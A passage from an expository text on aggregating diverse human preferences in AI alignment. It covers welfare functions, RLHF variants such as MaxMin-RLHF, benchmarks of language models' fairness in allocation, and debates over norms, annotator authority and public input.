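For the chatbot replies, Wojtowicz and colleagues compared maximising total utility, pooled RLHF, and the random-annotator system described earlier, which they call a random dictatorship. Annotators' welfare varied widely under all three, and each left some annotators below zero. The gap between the best-off and worst-off grew as choices became less random, because less random choices give more to the people who agree with them and take more from the rest.

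In all four datasets, the random dictatorship spread welfare most evenly when choices were nearly deterministic, and RLHF came a distant second. The two are equivalent in theory only if each person supplies the same share of the labels on every question.

The next table shows how much of the greatest possible total a random dictatorship loses by being more even. The majority margin measures how lopsided people's disagreements are, and the last column gives the share of choices left out of the fitting that the fitted utilities predicted correctly.

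| Dataset | Average majority margin | Total welfare lost | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 0.66 | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Chatbot replies | 0.60 | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Food donations | 0.52 | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Moral Machine | 0.41 | 41.8% | 60.1% |

Wojtowicz and colleagues observe that people in the kidney and food data mostly agreed on which way each feature should count but differed on how much. In the Moral Machine and chatbot data, many people wanted opposite things. This difference fits the top and bottom rows, where the choice of rule matters least and most, but not the middle two, because the food charity lost more than the chatbot.

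A likely reason is that people who agree about every feature can still disagree about the options. Suppose two volunteers both favour poorer recipients and shorter drives, but one cares mainly about poverty and the other mainly about distance. They will disagree whenever the poorer recipient is further away. The majority margin reflects such conflicts, and it predicts the order of all four losses. The food data also come from only 19 people, so their position in the table could easily change with a larger sample.

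The Moral Machine figure is also somewhat doubtful. The fitted utilities predicted only 60% of the held-back choices, and guessing would get half right. Errors in estimating people's preferences also look just like disagreement. The chatbot figure may also be too high for everyday use, since the annotators saw deliberately contrasting replies.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that a random dictatorship can lose almost all of the achievable total when a few people have a very strong preference and nearly everyone else has a weak preference the other way. The four datasets didn't show this pattern, but they also don't cover a case like the Pell Grant reply.

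Sometimes the rules pick the same option. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tests whether language models choose socially desirable actions in two-player games, and reports only the sum for most purposes because the sum, the product and the minimum largely agree. In a typical Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives both players the same payoff and the greatest total, so all three measures are highest there. The exception is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, they might get 3 each. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5, and a crash gives both 0. The sum is 6 whether one driver swerves or both do, but the product and the minimum are higher when both swerve.

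### What a floor costs the others

Wojtowicz and colleagues then maximised total welfare for the chatbot replies while setting a floor on each annotator's welfare. Nobody fell below the floor, but the average dropped, and dropped further as the floor rose towards zero. A floor of zero is always possible because a system that chooses by coin flip meets it. They prove that each further rise in the floor lowers the total by at least as much as an equal rise before it, so a loose floor that rules out only the worst outcomes gives up the least total welfare for the protection it provides.

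Suppose a system answers two yes-or-no questions. Most people prefer "yes" to both, by 3 points on the first question and 1 point on the second. One dissenter prefers "no" to both, by 1 point on the first and 3 points on the second. If the system always says "yes", everyone else is 2 points above what coin flips would give them and the dissenter is 2 points below. With a floor of zero, no one can do worse than under coin flips, and the best policy is to say "yes" to the first question every time and to the second a third of the time. This brings the dissenter up to exactly zero and reduces everyone else's gain by a third, from 2 points to 1.33.

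That bargain works because the dissenter and the majority care most about different questions. If the dissenter also cared three times as much about the first question, any gain for the majority would be an equal loss for the dissenter. With the floor in place, nobody could then do better than coin flips, however large the majority.

In the chatbot data, a small number of people accounted for nearly all of the loss caused by the floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced the single floor with a personal one, under which nobody could lose more than 5% of the most they could have gained. But these people are hard to identify reliably. When the researchers used two random halves of the data to make separate estimates of how each annotator's participation affected the others, the estimates had a correlation of only 0.39. A developer who relied on such estimates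 to enforce floors could make large concessions to people who didn't need them.

A weaker guarantee assumes that people have some "public spirit", measured by a number γ between 0 and 1. A person's loss multiplied by 1 − γ may not exceed the average gain multiplied by γ. At γ = 0, nobody may lose anything. In the example, if there are a thousand people, a γ just above one half lets the system answer "yes" to both questions again. The weaker guarantee stops one person from blocking a large benefit to everybody else, but somebody has to decide how much public spirit to expect of the person who loses.

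### Training with an explicit rule

Researchers had started to build welfare functions into training several years earlier. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) used a 70-billion-parameter language model to write statements that groups of four or five people in the UK could agree on. Each person first wrote down their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. The model produced 16 candidate statements, and a reward model used each person's written opinion to predict how strongly they would agree with each candidate. A welfare function then combined the predictions to choose a statement, which the group rated on a seven-point scale.

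The researchers took their welfare functions from the family of rules in which a setting, g, controls how much priority the worse off get, so they could switch between the sum, the product and the minimum without retraining anything. With the sum, on questions that divided the group, every member at least somewhat agreed with the chosen statement in 41% of rounds, compared with 32% when the researchers skipped the ranking step. People also preferred these statements to the best opinion written by a group member more than 65% of the time.

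The choice of welfare function, however, made no reliable difference. The statements chosen by each rule didn't reliably do best by that rule's own standard, though Bakker and colleagues had expected them to. The only clear difference was the opposite of what they expected, since statements chosen for the greatest sum left the least satisfied person happier than statements chosen for the greatest minimum did. The researchers suggest that a statement with a high average already tends to satisfy the people most likely to object.

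Another reason may be that the reward model was trained only to predict which of two statements the same person would prefer. Nothing in that training made the levels of different people's scores comparable, which using the minimum requires. The minimum may therefore protect whoever happens to have the lowest scores instead of the person who disagrees most.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies the minimum to groups of annotators. The method starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts their choices. It then refits each reward model to the annotators assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. While training the language model, it repeatedly finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the model to raise that reward.

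To show why this might be necessary, the researchers first trained a single reward model on preferences from two groups with different tastes and varied the groups' relative sizes. They used GPT-4 to simulate the annotators.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% |

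A group with a third of the annotators did no better than chance, and smaller groups did worse. The trained language models followed the same pattern. With a ratio of 10 to 1, GPT-4 judged the model's answers better suited to the minority than the untrained model's answers only 45% of the time, compared with 60% for MaxMin-RLHF. MaxMin-RLHF also did slightly better for the majority.

This comparison favors the method, because Chakraborty and colleagues describe fitting the separate reward models to an even mix of annotators. A single reward model trained on an even mix is a fairer comparison, and MaxMin-RLHF still did better for both groups in all three pairs of tastes, by between 0.8 and 8 percentage points. But there were only 50 test prompts, so each prompt counts for two percentage points. The researchers also didn't test the sum of the separate rewards, so the improvement may come from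 learning what each group wants rather than from putting the worst-off group first.

The method by Zhong and colleagues in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) leaves the choice of rule to the developer. Later work has dealt mostly with practical difficulties. *MPO* (2025) describes MaxMin-RLHF as unstable, because it balances competing objectives, and computationally demanding, because it needs several reward models as well as reinforcement learning. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), some of the work linking such methods to social choice is not yet settled practice.

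The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* concludes that methods of this kind reduce the dominance of large groups but their behaviour depends strongly on the welfare function. The welfare function should matter that much when groups want incompatible things, but Bakker and colleagues' result suggests that it matters much less when the model can search for a reply that most people like.

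### Whose feedback to collect

A developer can also apply a welfare function before training, when deciding whom to ask. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, an AI model predicts which reply each person would prefer, and the developer pays for real answers to only 20% of the comparisons. Each person's utility is the accuracy, from 0 to 100, of the labels that represent them. The method repeatedly picks the question whose answer would raise estimated welfare the most. The main experiments used synthetic people, whose recorded preferences were treated as the correct answers.

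Maximising the sum of utilities with double weight for a designated tenth of the people sent over a third of the questions to that group. The group's utility rose by 9 to 10 points, but the overall average and the utility of the worst-represented tenth both fell. With equal weights, increasing the priority for the worse off from g = 0 to g = 6 raised the utility of the worst-represented tenth by less than 0.3 points.

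On this scale, even a g of 6 gives only mild priority to people with lower utility. In one of the collections, the worst-represented tenth started at 77 and the average person at 82. The formula also adds 50 to everyone's utility, so a small gain for someone at 77 counts only about 1.25 times as much as the same gain for someone at 82.

Most of these differences disappeared once the researchers trained language models on the labels. In the two collections where they compared four combinations of settings, each measure of utility varied by at most 0.13 points. Choosing questions with their method instead of at random raised both average utility and utility for the worst-represented tenth by at least 0.37 points. Models trained with human answers to a fifth of the comparisons achieved 75 to 86% of the improvement in average utility that a full set would have brought. For these models, asking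 informative questions mattered more than deciding whom to favour. That might change if the settings differed more sharply or if people's preferences were harder to predict.

### Models that divide things up

Language models sometimes have to make allocations themselves, using whatever welfare function their training happened to produce. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) tested four models from 2024 on ten problems that an earlier study had given to people. In each problem, the task is to find the fairest way to divide several items, and sometimes a sum of money, among a few individuals, given how much each of them values each item. Each model received each problem 100 times.

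In one of their examples, two people value three items. The first values them at 45, 20 and 35, and the second at 35, 40 and 25.

| Division | Person 1 | Person 2 | Best by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 gets items 1 and 3, person 2 gets item 2 | 80 | 40 | Sum and product |
| Person 1 gets item 1, person 2 gets items 2 and 3 | 45 | 65 | Minimum |
| Person 1 gets item 3, person 2 gets item 1, nobody gets item 2 | 35 | 35 | Equality |

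People chose perfect equality far more often than the models did. In a problem where only one division was perfectly equal, 33% of people proposed it. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro never did. In another problem, where a small amount of money could make the division equal, 55% of people used it that way, compared with 8% of GPT-4o's answers and 2% or fewer of the other models'.

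This seems to be partly a matter of ability. The models' explanations show that they tended to hand out items one at a time, each to somebody who valued it highly. In the illustration, giving each item to whoever values it most produces the division with the greatest sum, whatever the model was aiming for. When Hosseini and Khanna offered a menu of divisions instead, GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal one more than 60% of the time in every problem they tried, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually did so more than 70% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 still picked it less than 2% of the time, so the difficulty of finding an equal division can't fully explain their choices.

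Instructions helped only a little. When told to care about minimising inequality, GPT-4o found the most equal division in about 17% of its answers, and the other models hardly ever did. The answers also changed with the order of the items or people in the prompt.

It is less clear that the models should copy people here. In nine of the ten problems, switching from the most equal division to another would have made somebody better off and nobody worse off. In the illustration, both people do better under the division with the greatest minimum than under the equal one. Leximin, the sum and the product would all rank the equal division lower, for the reason behind the levelling-down objection.

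In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 20 newer models on a longer task. Each model handed out maths problems and factual questions, one at a time, to 12 smaller language models of varying ability. The researchers measured efficiency by the number of correct answers relative to their cost, and fairness by how evenly the model spread the work, with 1 meaning that every recipient got the same amount. They multiplied the two for an overall score.

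| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the recipient with the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Favour the recipients with the best results | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (best model) | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Choose at random | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest-scoring model) | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a "strong default utilitarian orientation", but their figures suggest poor allocation more than a preference for maximising the total. No model was even 60% as efficient as the simple rule that favours the best performers, and GPT-5-High was both less fair and less efficient than DeepSeek-V3. Choosing at random scored higher than 15 of the 20 models. Models that did well in general chat also tended to rely on recipients' starting ratings, even when the results favoured other recipients.

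The benchmark also treats the number of tasks a recipient gets as that recipient's welfare. If every task is worth the same to whoever gets it, total welfare depends only on how many tasks the model hands out, so a utilitarian would have no reason to favour the best performers. The models saw only the three most recent rounds, while the simple rules used running totals, so part of the gap may be due to the models having less history to work from.

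The effects of prompting are easier to interpret. Limiting DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning lowered its fairness from 0.59 to 0.45 and raised its efficiency. Threatening ten of the models with penalties for inequality raised fairness by 0.08 on average, as did promising rewards for equality. Appeals to evidence or to the value of fairness had less than half that effect. Claude Sonnet 4 responded most strongly to the threats, gaining 0.23 in fairness and losing about a quarter of its efficiency. Every model scored lower than a rule that gives each task to whoever has had the fewest, so a developer who wants a particular balance would do better to write the rule into ordinary software than to rely on a prompt.

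*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared how 150 people and models as recent as GPT-5.6-Terra judge their own share when goods are divided. In each question, the participant is one of four pirates who have divided ten items of treasure, and is told what each item is worth to them. In some versions, participants say whether their share is acceptable, and in others, whether they would like to swap with another pirate.

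GPT-5.6-Terra gave the same answer as the matching person 61% of the time. Phi-4, a much smaller and older model, did so 67% of the time, so greater ability didn't bring the models closer to people. The models were stricter than people and more often called a share fair only if they preferred it to everyone else's. They readily accepted swaps that benefited both sides. People sometimes accepted a swap that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, while the models almost never did.

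The wording of the question affected which standard the models applied. Han and colleagues read the reasoning of three models and found that, when asked whether a share was acceptable, the models often checked whether it was worth at least a quarter of the treasure. When the models could see everyone's share and could swap, they reasoned mainly about their own gain. Training two of the models on the human answers improved them only unevenly, because they learned to give the most common answer to each kind of question and lost the variety in people's answers.

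## Whether the choice can be avoided, and who should make it

A developer whose system divides tasks or goods among people has to favour some of them, but many decisions don't require this. Each user could have a model that suits them, or a system could follow people's preferences only where they agree. Some researchers would have people negotiate standards for AI instead of combining their preferences.

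### A separate model for each person

Training a separate model for every user would be expensive, so researchers have built models with a setting that shifts the balance between two aims, such as helpfulness and brevity. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) tested when people need such a setting. They trained models with seven billion parameters, small by current standards, on seven pairs of aims, each including helpfulness.

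In data with human ratings, helpfulness and correctness favoured different replies only 3% of the time. Training improved both at every setting, so one model could serve everyone. Helpfulness and brevity favoured different replies 77% of the time, and in the main experiment no setting improved both. Somebody then has to choose a balance, and an adjustable model lets each user choose their own. But measuring the conflict beforehand didn't always predict whether training could improve both aims. In data with ratings from GPT-4, the aims conflicted less than 20% of the time, yet training made the second aim worse at every setting. Tsoi and Dönmez trace much of this to long, repetitive replies that distorted the scores.

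Letting users choose seems right when the result affects only them, as with the length of a reply. But many uses of AI affect other people. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it takes account of everyone it affects. In one of the paper's examples, the operator of a social network builds a recommendation system to keep users engaged, learns that it is increasing political polarisation, and keeps using it. The system already does what its operator wants, so tailoring it more closely to the operator's preferences wouldn't reduce the polarisation.

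Korinek and Balwit don't recommend preventing every harm to outsiders. A valuable system that displaces some jobs may be worth having if the benefits are large enough. But weighing benefits against harms requires a welfare function. Suppose an assistant gives its user 5 points and takes 2 points from each of two neighbours, who start at 4. The sum rises by 1 wherever the user starts. The product and the minimum both fall if the user goes from 10 to 15, but both rise if the user goes from 1 to 6.

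People can also divide into groups, each with its own system. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to diners who can't agree on a restaurant and split up. They note that this approach won't work for a government that needs one system for all its citizens, and that separate systems with competing goals may conflict.

They also suggest that one reply could serve several groups by listing a few answers chosen by vote. For the message about loss, the list could include both religious and secular answers, but whether it does can depend on the voting rule. Suppose 60% of people support only secular answers, 40% support only religious ones, and the list has three places. A proportional rule gives the smaller group one place, while a rule that takes the three most popular answers can give it none.

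### Following only what people agree on

Korinek and Balwit accept, partly because of Arrow's theorem, that society has no complete ranking of outcomes for an AI to follow. They propose that the AI follow only the comparisons people generally agree on, for example that it is good to save lives. A system is then socially aligned if none of its choices contradict that agreement. They compare this to human rights, which settle some important cases and leave others open. People who disagree about a choice may still agree to leave it to the operator, as they usually do with the design of a product. Korinek and Balwit leave the remaining conflicts to governance.

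As with Eckersley's partial orders, the system still has to act when the ranking doesn't order the options. Policies A, B and C gave three people utilities of (10, 9, 1), (8, 7, 3) and (4, 4, 4). Persons 1 and 2 rank the policies in the opposite order to person 3, so unanimous agreement doesn't rank any policy above another. A developer could therefore choose any of the three and call the system socially aligned. Even doing nothing favours the people who like existing arrangements, because it leaves those arrangements in place.

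Korinek and Balwit suggest accepting near-universal agreement in order to settle more cases. But any standard short of unanimity can bring back cycles. For example, if ten people rank ten options, and the first ranks them from 1 to 10, the second ranks them from 2 to 10 and puts 1 last, and so on, then each option loses to another by nine votes to one. This pattern is unlikely in practice, though a chatbot chooses among far more than ten possible replies. Korinek and Balwit also note that larger groups generally agree on less, so a chatbot with users worldwide would have the least agreement to rely on.

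### Negotiating norms instead

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems shouldn't aim to satisfy humanity's combined preferences. One of their reasons is that people's answers may not be about what matters. If a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories, most may say yes. That is good evidence of what users would enjoy, but it doesn't settle whether the model should write the stories. The copyright holders might deserve a veto. Similarly, if most annotators don't notice a slur against a minority, the majority label is a poor guide to harm.

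Another reason is practical. A single system that maximised the satisfaction of everyone's preferences would face the same impossible calculations as a central planner. Developers have little incentive to build one, because they answer to investors and governments rather than to humanity. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a system with that much power would more likely impose its creators' values.

They propose aligning each kind of AI system with norms suited to its role, which the people concerned would negotiate. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and an assistant would help its user without harming other people. People could agree on norms like these even if they would never agree on how to rank all possible outcomes. Self-interested companies could also accept them, as long as each gained from the others' compliance. An AI system would only have to learn a limited set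 of constraints, instead of what everybody wants.

Negotiation can also produce options that no one had proposed at the start. Religious and secular users might both accept a norm that a chatbot should go along with whatever beliefs the user has expressed, and ask when it can't tell what they are. Neither group gets its favourite default, but each may prefer this norm to the other group's default.

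However, people who all want an agreement can still disagree about its terms. If the three people in the example get nothing without an agreement, all three policies benefit everybody, so requiring mutual benefit doesn't rule any of them out. Nash's rule would select B. But if C is already in force and replacing it requires everyone's agreement, person 3 can veto both A and B.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that it may be enough for everyone to gain relative to an "originally fair bargaining position, subject to additional symmetry constraints". That position is a disagreement point and the constraints are a symmetry condition, which are two of the main parts of Nash's theory, so this version of their proposal does bring back a bargaining rule. They also suggest using norms that people would hypothetically agree on, to avoid the burden of real negotiations. This brings back a bargaining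 rule too, because whoever works out what people would agree on has to assume something about how they bargain.

They are more sympathetic to Scanlon's idea that standards should be justifiable to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. This still involves comparing people's objections, although it isn't a bargaining rule. Suppose we measure a person's objection to a policy by how much more they would get from their favourite one. The largest objection is 3 points for A, 2 for B and 6 for C, so B is the easiest to justify. If person 3's objections took absolute priority because that person is worst off, the answer would be C. Anyone who applies Scanlon's theory to this case has to make a similar judgment, even though the theory isn't a formula of either kind.

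Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that failing to agree often does little harm, because groups can run their own systems when outsiders are hardly affected. They also think people can agree on norms much more easily than on how to weigh everyone's preferences. Both points seem right, and they reduce the number of cases that need a common rule. But in the remaining cases, one group's system harms another, and personalisation couldn't settle those either.

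### What designers decide before they consult anyone

Baum argued that before designers consult anyone, they must decide whose views count (standing), how to identify those views (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). The argument applies to negotiations as well as votes, because in a negotiation somebody still has to decide who takes part, how they express what they want, and what counts as agreement.

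Baum considers why designers might want to defer to society's values. Some think people should have a say in decisions that affect them, and others would prefer not to deal with ethics. Baum thinks the first reason has some merit, although consulting people reduces the designers' influence without removing it. Baum thinks the second fails completely, because designers can't avoid ethical decisions by handing them over.

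Designers still influence the result through how they measure people's values. Suppose an environmentalist drives fast but thinks people should drive slowly. A car that learns from her driving will speed, while one that asks her how she ought to drive will save energy. A designer could defend either method as measuring her real values. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how people weigh the future against the present. The discount rates ranged from −6%, which counts future gains as more valuable than present ones, to infinity, which gives future gains no value. Some of the variation came from what people were weighing, such as money or health, but much of it seemed to come from the measurement methods. A designer who chooses a method may therefore be deciding how much weight an AI system gives the future.

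*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) explains why society's values can't determine whose values count or how to combine them. Society has no single set of combined values until somebody makes those decisions, so using the combined values to make them would be circular. Mahendra Prasad calls this the "democratic imposition problem", because a fair procedure can't start until somebody imposes some values.

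Voting on the voting rule doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the three people in the example must choose between the sum, the product and the minimum, and care only about which policy results. The sum leads to A, the product to B and the minimum to C, so each person ranks the rules just as they rank the policies. Whichever of the three rules they use to make the choice, they end up choosing that same rule. A majority vote would choose the sum by two to one, but person 3 could ask why the majority should decide. If they voted on that too, person 3 could raise the same objection again.

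The regress is less of a problem if people judge rules by more than the results they expect. Conitzer and colleagues think social choice theory can help decide who should give feedback, in what form, and how to combine it. They describe properties, such as resistance to exaggeration, that people could want in a rule without knowing which side it would favour. If one evaluator thinks a reply deserves a 3 and two others rate it 6, the average is 5. The first evaluator can lower the average to 4 by reporting 0, but the median stays at 6, so exaggerating gains nothing under a median rule. They suggest choosing who takes part by using research on how to select representative citizens' assemblies, electing representatives, or letting people delegate their say to others.

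This gives designers reasons for their choices that people on either side could accept, but it doesn't refute Baum. Desirable properties conflict with each other, and someone has to decide which population a representative assembly should represent before it can be selected.

Another reply is that a procedure can be fair without being free of values. People with different moral or religious beliefs support human rights for different reasons, and they might accept a procedure for governing AI in the same way, then criticise and revise it as they saw how it worked. This seems a more realistic way to stop the regress than searching for a perfectly neutral starting point. But people have to actually accept the procedure, and their agreement can be superficial. Two people may both want AI to be "fair" when one means that it should treat everybody by the same rules and the other means that it should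 reduce inequality. People whom the designers left out also need some way to object.

Baum suggests limiting what social choice decides. For example, an AI system could mainly maximise total experienced welfare, and follow society's values where doing so didn't significantly reduce the total. This would give some protection against anyone who tried to change the system's values by killing people who disagreed. But the designers would be imposing total utilitarianism themselves, so they would have to answer the objections to it.

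### Three roles for annotators

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that the right way to combine annotators' judgments depends on why those judgments matter. Annotators might extend the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to consider. They might provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they might have authority, meaning that their decision gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers disagree.

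| Role | Who should annotate | What disagreement usually means | How to combine labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Somebody has misjudged what the designers want | Majority is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Somebody is mistaken | Majority is often reasonable |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | The community is divided | Keep the percentages |
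| Authority | A random, representative group | People want different things | Requires an argument about fairness |

A majority can be strong evidence about facts. If 101 annotators each have an independent 60% chance of being right about a drug dose, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if 60% of annotators prefer a secular reply to the message about loss, that isn't evidence that the other 40% are mistaken. A survey of what the community thinks should report the 60–40 split. If the annotators instead have authority over the reply, the question is how much influence each side should have.

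Why representation matters depends on the annotators' role. If they only extend the designers' views, it's fine to choose people who resemble the designers. If they provide evidence about a community's views, an unrepresentative sample makes that evidence inaccurate, and Coyne thinks it can also wrong the people it leaves out. If they have the authority to decide for everyone else, representation matters more directly, because it is part of what entitles them to that authority. A model that could perfectly predict the public's answer to every question would be as good as a survey for finding out what people think, but its predictions wouldn't give anyone a say in the decision.

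Coyne thinks annotators can have authority only if they form a random or representative group and the designers consent to that authority. Much early training met neither condition. Coyne quotes OpenAI's researchers, who wrote in 2022 that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's researchers that year let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't select them for agreement. Coyne classes these annotators' judgments as evidence rather than authority. A company that presented either group as speaking for the public would be passing on responsibility for decisions it had largely made itself.

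Coyne recommends separate training processes for different qualities. The designers could decide on a chatbot's tone, knowledgeable people could check facts, a representative sample could show what a community finds offensive, and a group with authority could decide how to handle political controversies. This would prevent some obvious mistakes, such as dismissing a minority's political views as errors. But developers would still have to decide how to weigh the qualities when they conflict. Coyne replies that we can ask which of the three roles should settle that too, which is useful but starts the regress again.

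### What people choose when asked

One way to give people a say without letting them favour themselves is to have them choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, without knowing their own position. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested this in five studies with 2,508 participants in total. Participants who didn't know their position were more likely than those who did to choose a principle for an AI system that prioritised the worst-off, and more likely to endorse it on reflection.

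Weidinger and colleagues found that greater concern for fairness drove the difference, not attitudes to risk or political orientation. This matters to the dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi because people who don't know their position might protect the worst-off only out of caution, in case they turn out to be among them. The finding supports Rawls's claim that a standard of fairness is different from a rule for gambling. It doesn't show that people favour maximin, because many less extreme rules also give priority to the worse off.

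A principle can be more popular behind the veil without everyone choosing it, and somebody must then decide what to do about the people who chose differently. The study's results therefore fall short of the claim by Google DeepMind (2023), whose researchers led the study, that the veil is a way for a group with diverse opinions to reach consensus. The researchers, quoted in PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), said it was still an open question how to run a fair and inclusive process. They had tested only one situation, in which an AI assistant helped people with harvesting, and wanted to know whether the results would hold for other uses of AI and in other cultures.

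People's answers may also depend on what they are dividing. Many people in Hosseini and Khanna's experiment preferred equal shares of goods even when a less equal division would have hurt nobody, but they might not want a chatbot to apply that standard to its replies.

### How developers have combined public input

OpenAI's collective alignment project scores each criterion by multiplying its average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. This score is a compromise between the average rating and the total, which would multiply the average by the full number of raters. Suppose one person gives a criterion a rating of 3, and 81 people give another an average rating of 1. The first has the higher average, 3 to 1, and the second has the higher total, 81 to 3, but under the fourth-root formula they tie at 3. The choice of root therefore determines how much broad but mild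 support counts against one person's strong opinion. Because the researchers stated the formula and published the criteria, other people can see what it favours and propose alternatives.

In Anthropic's method, constitutional AI, a language model judges replies by a list of written principles. Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2022 that they had chosen the principles "in a fairly ad-hoc way" for research purposes. Conitzer and colleagues quote this remark in arguing for a more principled approach. In a later variant, collective constitutional AI, an outside group chooses the principles. Coyne thinks this gives the public some authority if the group is representative.

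This approach combines people's views in two stages. First, somebody decides how much support a principle needs to get onto the list. Then the model interprets the principles and resolves conflicts between them. The first stage can follow a published voting rule, but the second is harder to inspect. Coyne points out that a model learns what a word like "harmful" means from its training text. The people who wrote that text therefore influence how the model applies the public's principles, although nobody chose them to represent anyone.

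Publishing a rule lets people challenge it but doesn't by itself give them control over the system. By Coyne's standard, a survey provides evidence about what the public wants, but its participants have authority only if the company has agreed to act on their decision.
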